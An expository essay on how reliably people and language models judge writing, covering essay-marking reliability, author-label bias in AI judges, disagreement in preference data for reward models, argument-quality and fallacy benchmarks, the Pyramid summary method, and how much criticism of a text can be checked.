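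However, averaging cancels settled tastes as well as slips. An essay that half the readers love and half dislike can get the same average as one that everybody finds mediocre. To separate slips from tastes, researchers need the same people to grade the same essays twice. Suppose the grades of different readers correlate at 0.31, and each reader's grades correlate at 0.70 with the grades they give a month later. In a simple model, 31% of the variation comes from merit that all readers recognise, 39% from stable personal standards, and 30% from chance.

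Haswell and Elliot describe Douglas Finlayson's 1951 study of repeated marking, which used essays by 197 Edinburgh schoolchildren. He estimated that if a team of four marked the essays twice, the two sets of pooled marks would correlate at 0.94. For a team of three, the reliability was 0.79 once he allowed for the markers' individual quirks and the children's good and bad days. So a team can be very consistent with itself even though another team, or an essay written on another day, would have produced somewhat different marks.

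### What training changes

Diederich had already tried to bring readers' marks closer together at the University of Chicago in the 1940s. In his 1946 account, which Haswell and Elliot summarise, readers marked the same four or five papers and compared results. Their marks moved closer but didn't become identical. Once readers had largely agreed on standards, they had to re-examine only about one paper in ten or twelve. For those, the two readers explained their marks to each other and compromised, so part of the final agreement came from this procedure.

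A shared scoring scale doesn't necessarily remove disagreement between markers. In a 1960 study by C. C. Anderson, three markers scored eight essays by each of 55 students on a scale that gave set weights to thought, style and sentence structure. The markers disagreed about 78% of the students, though having eight essays per student gave them many chances to differ.

Agreement between readers also depends on the type of writing. Ann Coward compared readers' marks on four tasks from a 1949 examination for American diplomats. Agreement was lowest on a 300-word report about a table of statistics, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.63. Readers could check a report's figures against the table, but they evidently still disagreed about its quality.

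Readers may also agree more because they use the same shortcut. Ellen Nold and Sarah Freedman studied timed essays by 22 Stanford students. The scorers' marks correlated at 0.85, and of the features Nold and Freedman counted, length was by far the best predictor, explaining 20% of the variation in scores. Longer essays may have been better because they developed more ideas, or the scorers may have been impressed by length alone. If training taught readers to reward length, they would agree more even if their judgment got worse. The person in Sibley's example, who has no taste but learns rules by observation, could then agree with them by rewarding length too.

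Freedman later tested what affects teachers' scores by having people rewrite 32 student essays to be strong or weak in particular respects. Teachers scored the new versions on a four-point scale, and those with strong content averaged 1.06 points more than those with weak content. Mechanics, such as spelling and punctuation, made a difference of about half a point. The teachers' scores therefore depended substantially on what the essays contained.

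An alternative to training is to average independent opinions. In a British experiment from the 1960s, James Britton and colleagues had three people mark each of 500 examination compositions, with very short written instructions and no briefing. The reliability of their pooled marks was 0.77, higher than that of two official examiners who used their usual detailed scheme. Part of this advantage came from having a third reader, since by the formula above two of Britton's readers would have reached only about 0.69. The pooled marks also agreed better with separate judgments of the essays' qualities than the examiners' marks did.

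Some scholars of writing object that scoring guides produce conformity. Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, quotes Bob Broad's charge that the 1961 study "set out to simplify and standardize" the evaluation of writing. Haswell had once made a similar criticism but came to think it unfair to Diederich, who hated reducing students to grades. Diederich later turned the five factors into a scale with eight criteria, which Haswell describes as a common vocabulary to help teachers resolve their differences.

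Readers who share a vocabulary for judging writing also share a standard once an examiner fixes how much each quality counts. If a marking guide gives half the marks to ideas, readers who care most about wording will give marks closer to those of readers who care most about ideas. Their agreement isn't evidence that ideas should count for half, because the examiner chose that weight. An examiner may still have a good reason to fix the weights, since students deserve marks that don't depend on which reader they get.

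### When the author's name changes the verdict

Hume's demand for freedom from prejudice is easier to test than most of his conditions, because researchers can change what readers believe about a text without changing the text. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, did so with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 exercises in English translation and had GPT-4, a model from 2023, write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models, none newer than mid-2025, chose which of two passages better matched the intended style. Some saw no authors' names, some saw the correct names, and others saw the names swapped.

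| Information about the author | People who chose the AI passage | Models that chose the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels raised the AI passages' share by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 points among models. All 13 models showed a larger effect than people did. The models' preference persisted when the labels were "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. In a second experiment with passages by 14 models, the effect among AI judges was 25.8 points.

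These shifts can't be justified by arguing, as a literary critic might, that the author's identity is part of a work's meaning. The question was how well a passage matched a style, and the swapped labels were false.

One exercise had an objective test because it was a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e". The published translation never used the letter, but GPT-4's version used it nine times. Models chose the faulty version 28.9% of the time when it was attributed to an AI and 63.9% of the time when it was attributed to a person. One model, GPT-4o Mini, praised it for leaving out the letter throughout. People chose the faulty version less often when it was attributed to a person (18.2%) than to an AI (38.7%), but each group had only about 30 people, so the difference may be partly chance.

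On a passage in Cockney dialect, where no rule determines which version is better, the models chose the AI version 23.1% of the time with correct labels and 89.7% of the time when the labels were swapped. Their critiques praised the translator's phonetic spelling as a commitment to the accent when the labels were correct, but called the same spelling caricatured or nearly incomprehensible when they were swapped.

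Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of such explanations, in which the same model discussed the same two passages under correct and swapped labels. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of pairs. When both explanations discussed whether the passages obeyed a formal rule, that argument favoured different passages 30.1% of the time. For arguments about clarity, the figure was 9.0%. Anyone can check a formal rule, but it only helps a judge who does so. The models wrote their explanations after choosing, so these figures show how they justified their choices and may not show how they made them.

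Knowing the author's name can bias judges in the same direction, and this may even make them agree more. Hiding the name corrects the bias, but averaging their judgments can't, because the judges share it.

### Why people disagree about AI answers

People who compare AI answers for training purposes often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two sets of such comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, each with at least 10,000 pairs of answers and several raters per pair. Leaving aside cases where raters had at most slight preferences, it found that they disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

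They then analysed samples of the disputed pairs by hand and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes. The categories below are the most relevant to writing.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
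| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Some people want a list of things to consider and others want a quick reply, much as Hume's readers differed over concise and copious prose. Raters in MultiPref also often disagreed about whether and how a model should refuse a request.

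Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of these disagreements come from individual preferences, not raters' mistakes. Their table supports this, but not conclusively. Careless raters will also split over answers that happen to differ in length, so a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the split. Three of the researchers labelled the causes independently, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was above the usual threshold for tentative conclusions for MultiPref (0.68) but below it for HelpSteer2 (0.62). The evidence would be stronger if the same raters judged the pairs again and made the same choices.

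As with the council's "short" briefing, the person who made an unclear request can often say what they meant. When one user told a model to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server and the other imitated its command prompt. Both readings of the request are reasonable, so raters with identical tastes may prefer different answers. Raters may also disagree about an error because some miss it, or because some see it but think it trivial.

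Reward models usually learn from the majority's choice, which hides these differences. In a common design, the Bradley–Terry model, each answer gets a score, and the predicted chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one answer in disputed pairs about as strongly as in pairs on which people agreed, although the scores should be equal if readers split evenly. With another design, which predicts helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, the gap between the two answers' scores in disputed pairs was also closer to the gap in agreed pairs than to the gap in ties. It averaged 1.57 where raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 where they had strong and opposite preferences, and 0.86 where most of them called it a tie.

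Equal scores wouldn't fully solve the problem, since they can mean either that nobody cares which answer wins or that everyone has a preference and opinion is evenly split. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. These models were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, improving AUROC by 0.16 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

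### Telling noise from taste

The way a disagreement is resolved is a clue to its cause. If an editor skims the briefing, calls it trite and changes her mind on a second reading, her first verdict was noise. If she likes it less after learning that a machine wrote it, her verdict is biased. If she and her colleague disagree because they have different readers in mind, they can ask the council who the briefing is for.

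General merit is much like a quantity that individual readers measure badly. When essays vary widely in quality, averaging the scores of enough readers gives a stable ranking, and deliberately improving the content raises the scores. Hume's joint verdict is therefore a reasonable standard for general merit, and someone who ranks a very poor essay above a very good one has probably made a mistake.

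Readers seem to have different preferences about how much ideas should count relative to wording, how long an answer should be, and how plain its prose should be. Evidence for this includes the schools of thought in the 1961 study and the many disagreements over length and format among people who rate AI answers.

The dispute over "game-changer" could be of either kind. To find out which, the editors would have to reread the sentence as a councillor would, compare it with other briefings and ignore who wrote it. If one still finds it lively and the other trite, the council can choose the style it prefers, and neither editor need be wrong.

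## Which flaws lie between fact and taste?

Some complaints are mixed, meaning that critics can prove part of the complaint and informed readers can disagree about the rest. Examples include complaints that a draft draws a conclusion about a whole city from one street, omits something nobody asked for, or misleads readers with true sentences.

### What can be wrong with an argument

A critic who calls an argument weak may mean that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, that a premise is false, that a premise is irrelevant, that the premises give too little support, or that the argument won't persuade anyone.

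An argument is deductively valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025), in *The Shift from Logic to Dialectic in Argumentation Theory*, give this example: President Biden is a cat, all cats like fish, so President Biden likes fish. The argument is valid, but it isn't sound, because soundness also requires true premises and the first premise is false. Its validity doesn't depend on the audience, since anyone who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion has misunderstood the words.

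Scholars of everyday argument usually ask whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to support it, because validity and soundness don't determine whether an argument is useful. "All cats are mammals, therefore all cats are mammals" is sound, but it won't convince anyone who doubts the conclusion. An "organic" sticker on an orange is a good reason to expect fewer pesticides, even though the inference isn't valid, since someone may have stuck it on the wrong orange.

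Ivanova and Gubelmann argue that all three depend on the audience. Shoppers who think food companies always lie may find the sticker insufficient, or even irrelevant, so a writer has to prove more to them. But their distrust doesn't change whether the stickers are true, and an inspection of the orchards could show that the shoppers are wrong.

Persuasiveness, by contrast, is an effect on readers. Stab and Gurevych (2017) point out in *Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays* that good presentation can disguise an illogical argument but can't make it more logical.

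### From one street to a whole city

With the accident figure corrected, the draft argues that accidents fell by a quarter on one street with a cycle lane, so the whole city needs cycle lanes. A critic can show that this argument is invalid by describing a case where the premise is true and the conclusion false. For example, the lane may have worked because the street is unusually wide, and most other streets may be too narrow for one.

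The critic can also name the missing premises that would make the conclusion follow: that cycle lanes reduce accidents as much on other streets, and that the city needs any measure that does so. The critic can then report that the draft gives no evidence for either, and a reader can verify all of this.

Nobody can look up how much evidence would be enough, though statistics can help with part of the question. If the lane had no effect, accidents happen independently, and the periods before and after are equally long, each of the 70 accidents was equally likely to fall in either period. The second period would then have 30 or fewer about 14% of the time, so chance could explain the drop even on this street. If ten streets with new lanes had each gone from 40 accidents to 30, the probability of a total drop at least that large by chance would be only about one in 10,000.

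However, the council cannot calculate how small the probability has to be, or how closely the ten streets must resemble the rest of the city. A councillor who thinks cycle lanes are cheap and easy to remove can reasonably accept weaker evidence than one who would have to cut bus services to pay for them.

### How far experts agree about arguments

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) combined earlier theories into 15 dimensions of argument quality. Three experts then scored short online debate texts from 1 to 3 on each dimension. The table gives the agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) between the two experts who agreed most, for the 304 texts that all three considered argumentative.

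| Dimension | Question | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | How good is the argumentation as a whole? | 0.51 |
| Cogency | Are the premises acceptable, relevant and sufficient? | 0.44 |
| Local acceptability | Is a premise worth believing? | 0.46 |
| Local relevance | Does a premise count for or against the conclusion? | 0.47 |
| Local sufficiency | Do the premises together justify the conclusion? | 0.44 |
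| Reasonableness | Does the text help resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept? | 0.50 |
| Global acceptability | Would the audience accept these arguments and how the author states them? | 0.44 |
| Global relevance | Does the text help people reach a conclusion on the issue? | 0.42 |
| Global sufficiency | Does it answer the objections one would expect? | 0.27 |
| Effectiveness | Does it persuade the audience? | 0.45 |
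| Credibility | Does it make the author seem trustworthy? | 0.37 |
| Emotional appeal | Does it create emotions that make the audience more open? | 0.26 |
| Clarity | Is the language correct, unambiguous and no more complex than necessary? | 0.35 |
| Appropriateness | Does the language suit the issue? | 0.36 |
| Arrangement | Do the parts come in the right order? | 0.39 |

Every figure is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, even though choosing the best pair of experts raises the figures. In an earlier trial with seven raters and simpler instructions, alpha was at most 0.22 on any dimension. The experts agreed somewhat more about logic than about style, but the gap between relevance (0.47) and clarity (0.35) is small. Experts may therefore disagree about a complaint even when it is classed as logical.

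The low figure for global sufficiency is partly a statistical effect. Most of the texts answered no objections, and 231 of the 304 got the lowest score, so chance alone would produce much of the experts' agreement.

The experts also had no particular audience to keep in mind. Ivanova and Gubelmann found that one of the experts gave the same score to the local and global versions of acceptability, relevance and sufficiency more than 80% of the time. They suspect that raters imagine their own audience when nobody specifies one. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) describes more lasting causes of disagreement, including raters' life experiences, personalities and values.

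People agree much more on a narrower question. Stab and Gurevych asked three annotators whether the premises in paragraphs from student essays gave enough support for the claim. On 433 paragraphs, they agreed 91% of the time, with an alpha of 0.77. One essay claimed that tourism harms natural habitats in the countries people visit, and its only evidence was damage to Australia's Great Barrier Reef. This counted as insufficient because one example can't support a general claim. The argument about cycle lanes has the same flaw.

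The annotators had practised together on 20 arguments and had a guideline developed from 64 others, so they may have agreed partly because they shared a rule. Many of their disagreements came from the wording of the claims. One student claimed that too much television "can" harm communication skills. One example is enough to support that, but annotators tended to overlook the "can". Another claimed that cities offer "many" opportunities, and it was unclear how many examples that required. Annotators also seemed more willing to accept long arguments.

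A critic should therefore check how strong a claim is before calling its evidence insufficient. If the briefing said only that cycle lanes can reduce accidents, evidence from one street might be enough, provided the lane caused the drop.

### Naming the fallacy

Critics often attack an argument by naming a fallacy, a recognised type of bad reasoning. Drawing a conclusion about a city from one street, for example, is a hasty generalisation. People often disagree about which label fits, even though the labels sound precise.

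*MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 200 texts that allows several correct labels for the same passage. In one text, someone argues that a candidate who won the last New Hampshire primary will also win the next. If the two results are unrelated, the fallacy is false causality. If the earlier win helps by making the candidate better known, the fallacy is causal oversimplification, because the speaker ignores everything else that affects an election. Helwe and colleagues accept both labels, and 65 of the 203 passages they marked have at least two. For some passages they also accept "no fallacy", so a reader who doesn't flag them isn't penalized.

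Four other people then annotated 20 of the texts. Their average F1 score was 0.75 for judging whether a text was fallacious, 0.35 for identifying the broad type of fallacy (emotion, credibility or logic) and 0.19 for identifying the specific fallacy. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, scored 0.63, 0.20 and 0.14 on the full benchmark. Some drop is expected, because there were more than 20 specific fallacies to choose from and annotators also had to mark the right sentences. Still, people were much better at noticing a bad argument than at classifying it. A critic who chooses the wrong label may still have found a real flaw, so an overseer should pay more attention to the explanation than to the label.

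Whether an argument is fallacious can depend on the standard. Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy as an argument whose premises don't entail its conclusion. Taken strictly, this definition would make the inference from the organic sticker a fallacy, along with most everyday reasoning.

A critic can also recognise a type of argument without noticing that the writer has used it properly. The philosopher Douglas Walton described common patterns of argument, which he called schemes, and listed critical questions for each. For an appeal to an expert, one question is whether the person cited is an expert in the relevant field. An argument about the climate passes that test if it cites a climatologist, but not if it cites a talk-show host.

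Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, tested whether AI systems can tell fallacies from good arguments that use the same schemes. They had a model write good arguments using the schemes of fallacies in an existing benchmark. Three people checked 72 of these arguments, and 67 passed as valid. A small classifier trained on the benchmark wrongly flagged 58.9% of the new arguments as fallacies, compared with 16.6% of the benchmark's own fallacy-free texts.

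Larger models without this training showed a smaller gap between the two kinds of text, but all of them flagged more of the benchmark's own fallacy-free texts than the classifier did. When asked to name any fallacy it found, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 24.1% of the benchmark's fallacy-free texts and 37.6% of the new arguments. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 53.9% and 66.6%, and Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, flagged 32.5% and 33.0%. When Singh and colleagues asked only whether an argument was fallacious, all three models flagged the new arguments less often than the benchmark's own texts. The rate of false alarms therefore depends heavily on the wording of the question.

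The models' choice of label was more consistent. Singh and colleagues also had good arguments written on the same topics but with different schemes. Sonnet 5 applied the original fallacy's label 31.0 percentage points more often to arguments that shared the fallacy's scheme than to arguments that didn't. The difference was 45.6 points for Haiku 4.5 and 25.5 for Qwen. For example, a model may label a sound appeal to a climatologist as a fallacious appeal to authority. None of the models reasoned step by step before answering, though doing so might have helped.

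To show that a fallacy label fits, a critic has to say which critical question the argument fails. For the cycle lane argument, the question is whether one street is enough to represent the city, and the draft gives no reason to think it is.

### When people judge persuasiveness

People agree even less about which arguments persuade. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read pairs of arguments for the same side of a case and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, while random choices would have produced about 90 agreements. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose which of two arguments they would recommend to a friend for a speech. Their agreement, corrected for chance using kappa, was 0.12.

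Models can predict such preferences to some extent. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed with one another on 56% of pairs, while a model agreed with the majority on 72%. A majority is easier to match than an individual because combining votes cancels out some of each person's quirks, so the higher figure doesn't mean the model is a better judge of arguments than a person. The majority may also prefer the weaker argument.

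Models that judge arguments may share quirks too. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used three models and three people to rate AI reasoning about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The models ranked the set-ups consistently, but their ratings matched one another more closely than they matched human judgment. The quality of the reasoning was also almost unrelated to whether the AI had predicted the court's decision correctly. For the cycle-lane briefing, this suggests that a second model's approval of an argument is weak evidence that the conclusion is right.

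### Content that nobody asked for

Suppose that, according to the source document, the police changed how they recorded minor accidents during the trial. The council didn't ask about this and the draft doesn't mention it. A critic can prove the omission by searching the draft, but every short briefing leaves out most of its source, so the critic still has to argue that the draft should have mentioned the change.

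The Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, measures what people consider important enough to include in a summary. Several people independently summarise the same source. Annotators then divide the summaries into content units, which are single pieces of information regardless of wording, and weight each unit by the number of summaries that contain it. Usually only a few units appear in every summary and many appear in just one, so the units form a pyramid when stacked by weight.

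Suppose four council officers each summarise the document about the cycle lane, without a list of points to cover.

| Content unit | Officers who included it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents fell from 40 to 30 | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| The trial cost 240,000 pounds | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| Shopkeepers objected | A, B, D | 3 |
| Buses ran more slowly | B, C | 2 |
| The police changed how they recorded accidents | C | 1 |
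| The council painted the lane green | D | 1 |

In its original form, the score is

score = total weight of the draft's units ÷ highest total possible with that number of units

A draft that gives the accident figures, the cost and the colour of the lane has a total weight of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. The best three units add up to 4 + 4 + 3 = 11, so the score is 9/11, or 0.82. If the writer replaces the colour with the bus delays, the score rises to 10/11, or 0.91. A later version of the score divides by the best total for a summary of average length, so a draft also loses points for including too little.

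Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (*The Pyramid Method*) designed the method to allow for equally good summaries with different content. In this example, a draft with only the accident figures and the objection scores 7/8, and so does one with only the cost and the objection.

But the recording change has the same weight as the green paint. A draft with the accident figures, the cost and the objection gets a perfect score without mentioning that the police changed how they record accidents, even if that change explains the entire drop. Officer C may have been the only one to read the document carefully. The Pyramid method weights a point by how many people included it, which may not match how important it is.

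The weights also depend on who writes the summaries. Four shopkeepers would probably give parking more weight than four road engineers would. With so few writers, chance also affects the weights. If half of all council officers would mention the bus delays, a random group of four would give the delays a weight of 0 or 1 about 31% of the time.

Counting lets a reader check part of the complaint. The critic can replace "You left out something important" with "three of four officers included the objection, and you didn't." For the recording change, the critic needs to argue instead that the draft uses the accident figures as evidence and that the change makes those figures unreliable. A reader can check that connection without counting how many people noticed it.

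### True sentences that mislead

A draft can include all the important facts and still give a false impression. Suppose the source document also reports that accidents fell by a quarter in the rest of the city, where there were no new cycle lanes. One version of the briefing reads:

> Accidents on the street fell by a quarter, from 40 to 30, after the cycle lane opened. The trial cost 240,000 pounds. Some shopkeepers objected to the loss of parking. In the rest of the city, which had no new lanes, accidents also fell by a quarter.

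Another version reads:

> Accidents on the street fell from 40 to 30 after the cycle lane opened. This was a drop of a quarter, the same as in the rest of the city, where there were no new lanes. The trial cost 240,000 pounds. Some shopkeepers objected to the loss of parking.

Both versions are accurate and contain the same facts. But a hurried councillor who reads the one that opens with the drop of a quarter may conclude that the lane prevented ten accidents and never connect this with the last sentence. Putting the two drops side by side makes it clear that accidents might have fallen without the lane.

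"This version is slanted" is hard to check. The critic could instead predict that councillors who read it will believe, contrary to the source, that accidents decreased more on this street than in the rest of the city. To test the prediction, an overseer can randomly give each version to half of a group of readers, allow them as much time as a councillor would have, and ask them whether accidents decreased more on this street.

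Suppose 60 of 100 people who read the version with the citywide figure at the end wrongly answer yes, compared with 15 of 100 who read the other version. Both versions state the same facts, so the difference of 45 percentage points is good evidence that the arrangement misled people. Without the second group, careless reading or an existing belief in cycle lanes might explain the 60 wrong answers.

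The source must settle the question. If the overseer asked whether the city should build more cycle lanes, the two groups might also answer differently. That would show that the arrangement influences readers, but not which version is at fault, because no document contains the right answer.

The choice of readers also matters. Road engineers might look for the citywide figure wherever it was, so a version that misleads councillors might not mislead them. Running such a test for every complaint would be expensive, but an overseer can do a rough version alone by writing down what the draft seems to show and comparing this with the source. The overseer has to do this before reading the critique, because a critique that points out the citywide figure would correct the false impression.

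A full test shows how many people each version misled, but the council still has to decide how many is too many. Some readers will misunderstand any text, and 15 of the 100 people who read the clearer version got the answer wrong.

### Whether a flaw exists and how much it matters

A critic can often prove that a draft has a weak argument, an omission or misleading emphasis, but not how much the flaw should count against the draft. For example, a reader can confirm that a draft has evidence from only one street, that it doesn't mention a change in police records, or that most readers come away with a false belief.

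There are exceptions. Readers may disagree about whether a flaw exists if they interpret a word like "many" differently. And people can sometimes settle how severe a flaw is by asking what the reader will use the text for. If the council is only deciding whether to try a cycle lane on a second street, generalizing from one street to the whole city does little harm, because the second trial will provide some of the missing evidence. But if the council is about to pay for lanes across the city, the same generalization may be the worst flaw in the briefing.

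A critic can therefore make a flaw's severity easier to judge by naming the decision it could change. Councillors may still disagree about how severe the flaw is. One might vote against the lanes after learning that accidents fell everywhere, while another might support them anyway because they make cycling more pleasant. Both accept that the briefing was misleading, but correcting it would change only the first councillor's vote.

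When people rate critiques to train a model, one rater may reject a critique because the flaw isn't there and another because the flaw is trivial. If the overseer asks only whether the critique is good, the model gets the same signal for an invented flaw as for a real but minor one. Asking separately whether the flaw exists and how severe it is would distinguish the two cases.

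## How much of the criticism that writing receives can be checked?

A reader can check four of the seven critiques (57%) of the cycle-lane briefing. But the list is invented, and the count gives a wrong cost the same weight as a disputed word. To find the share in real criticism, someone would have to collect complaints about many texts, decide which ones a reader can check, and decide how much each one matters. Several studies have done parts of this, usually for other purposes, and their percentages measure different things.

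### Complaints about summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise summaries, using about 15,000 critiques that people had written. Each summary answered a question about one aspect of a short story, Wikipedia entry or web article, such as the story's setting. The critics sorted their complaints into four categories:

- coverage: the summary leaves out relevant information;
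- accuracy: it contains incorrect information;
- coherence: it is badly written, confusing or nonsensical;
- other.

They also rated each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical. Each level was supposed to be about twice as severe as the one below it.

Saunders and colleagues then tested whether the model could help people find flaws. People listed as many flaws as they could in a summary of a long passage, either alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the others, which included both honest summaries and deliberately misleading ones with a flaw that was hard to spot.

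With help, people listed about 50% more flaws. The number rose in every category and at every level of severity, but most for coverage and for minor flaws. Most of the model's own critiques were about coverage. The model had to produce a critique even when a summary was perfect, which may have encouraged small complaints.

Some complaints that a summary leaves something out can be checked, while others are partly a matter of taste. One question was about a story's setting, and the summary described a medieval kingdom but left out that it was in a video game, Minecraft. A critic can settle that complaint by pointing to the question and the story. Another question was about Noël Oakeshott's family, and the summary mentioned her four children but not their names. The model wrote several slightly different versions of this objection, and a rater accepted it. Anyone can confirm that the names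 are missing, but careful readers could disagree about whether a short summary needs them.

The four categories therefore don't show what share of the criticism can be checked. Readers can usually check a complaint about accuracy and usually need judgment to assess one about coherence, but the largest category includes both complaints they can check and complaints that need judgment.

Saunders and colleagues also asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge whether other people's critiques of those summaries were valid. These writers accepted 73% of the critiques from people who had worked alone and 71% of those from people with help. With help, the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. People with help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people working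 alone.

A valid critique can't always be checked. For example, a writer may accept a complaint about style because she shares the critic's taste. These writers also knew which flaw they had planted and were judging complaints about their own work, so they may have been too quick to dismiss complaints about anything else.

When people compared two critiques of the same summary, they agreed roughly 75% of the time on which was more helpful. If we ignore ties, random answers would agree 50% of the time, so the agreement corrected for chance is only about 0.5. People agreed about equally often when they compared summaries. Judging critiques was apparently no easier than judging summaries, at least for these short texts.

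### Complaints about scientific papers

Reviews of scientific papers are a harder test because experts write them about claims that other experts have tried to defend. Ou and colleagues started with 1,575 public reviews of 378 papers rejected by the AI conference NeurIPS. They kept only reviews that discussed language-processing papers and contained certain words associated with claims, which left 60 reviews of 41 papers. They marked 168 criticisms that disputed something a paper claimed, and could link 120 of them (71%) to one or more specific claims in the paper.

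The researchers left out complaints about omissions, unclear writing and missing references to earlier work, as well as complaints about a paper as a whole. Many of those are checkable and many are not, so the share of checkable criticism in complete reviews could be higher or lower than 71%.

Linking a criticism to a claim also only shows a reader where to look. One reviewer objected to a line about models performing poorly, because the models' scores might have been lower by chance. A reader can find the line and check whether the paper tests for chance, but has to judge how strong the evidence should be. This makes it a mixed flaw, like the complaint about one street and a whole city.

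The researchers couldn't always agree on what to count. In a pilot, six of them marked the criticisms in the same five reviews. Their selections had an average F1 of 0.52, even though the measure gave partial credit when two people marked slightly different parts of the same passage. Five of them then chose which claims each criticism disputed, and their F1 for exact matches was 0.29. Only one person marked each review in the main collection, so other researchers might have found more or fewer than 168 criticisms and linked a different number to claims.

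The researchers also barely agreed on how subjective or how well-founded each criticism was. Alpha was 0.13 for one question and 0.18 for the other, though the paper's table and text differ on which figure belongs to which question.

Agreement was much better on some questions about a criticism's topic. Alpha was 0.78 for whether it concerned the novelty of the work, 0.52 for related work, and 0.00 for clarity, which is no better than chance. Ou and colleagues suggest that complaints about novelty and related work are easy to recognise because reviewers use words like "novel" or cite another paper; subjective complaints have no such obvious sign.

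Experts disagree about which criticisms are matters of fact and which are matters of taste, so two experts sorting the same reviews might report quite different shares of checkable criticism. The pilot was small, but its experts disagreed enough that a single expert's count deserves little trust.

Asking a model to sort the criticisms wouldn't remove the problem. When Ou and colleagues gave the main collection to o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, its ratings of subjectivity agreed with the human ratings at an alpha of 0.30. That is higher than the researchers' agreement with each other in the pilot, but less than half the usual minimum for tentative conclusions.

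### Checkable claims in different kinds of text

Another approach is to count the claims in a text that could turn out to be false. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses a language model to extract verifiable claims, then compares each with web search results. It defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state in enough detail to identify what it refers to in the real world. This excludes advice, opinions, fiction and comparisons such as "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape", from an explanation of a plant pigment.

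They applied the method to texts that models had written in response to 200 prompts of each type. The density of claims varied enormously.

| Type of text | Verifiable claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Stories | 0.03 |
| Answers to assorted requests that ChatGPT users had shared | 0.92 |
| Explanations for non-experts | 1.71 |
| Answers to questions about history | 1.90 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
| Continuations of non-fiction books | 2.31 |

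The stories averaged 34 sentences, so each contained about one verifiable claim. These figures are the average number of claims per sentence, not the share of sentences that contain a claim. A biography can average two claims per sentence even if some sentences give only an opinion, because others give several facts, such as a date and a place.

Critics of a biography therefore have far more opportunities to find a factual error than critics of a story. But the method covers only claims about the world. A story can also contradict itself, ignore the prompt or run to twice the requested length, and a critic can demonstrate any of these without checking facts about the world. The figure of 0.03 claims per sentence therefore probably understates how much criticism of fiction can be checked.

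A verifiable claim can also be hard to verify. Three people checked a sample of 320 such claims, using up to ten search results for each claim. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and left about 42% unsettled. The three people agreed well on the claims they all checked, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.73. One unsettled claim, that a certain journal had published a systematic review about nicotine in 2019, was too general to verify because it didn't identify the review.

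The search results showed that nine of the 320 claims were false and 176 were true. If a critic had called any of the other 135 false, neither the critic nor the writer could have proved their case without a longer search. The number of claims that can be checked in principle may therefore be almost twice the number that a hurried reader can settle.

Researchers still use this method with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it with GPT-5 to measure the accuracy of long answers. The score depends on the proportion of claims that the search results support and on the number of supported claims relative to what is typical for the subject. Opinions and comparisons don't affect the score, so two answers with the same claims get the same score, even if one is livelier.

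### Marking schemes and rubrics

Teachers' marking schemes show how many marks a panel thinks each quality deserves. For *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a panel adapted a Korean national framework into 16 criteria worth 100 points. Content was worth 40 points, organisation 10 and expression 50.

These headings don't separate checkable flaws from matters of taste any better than coverage and coherence do. One criterion is whether an essay has enough evidence, which is partly checkable and partly a matter of taste. The panel also added creativity of content and creativity of expression to the national framework, at 10 points each, so a fifth of the marks depends on creativity because this panel wanted to reward it.

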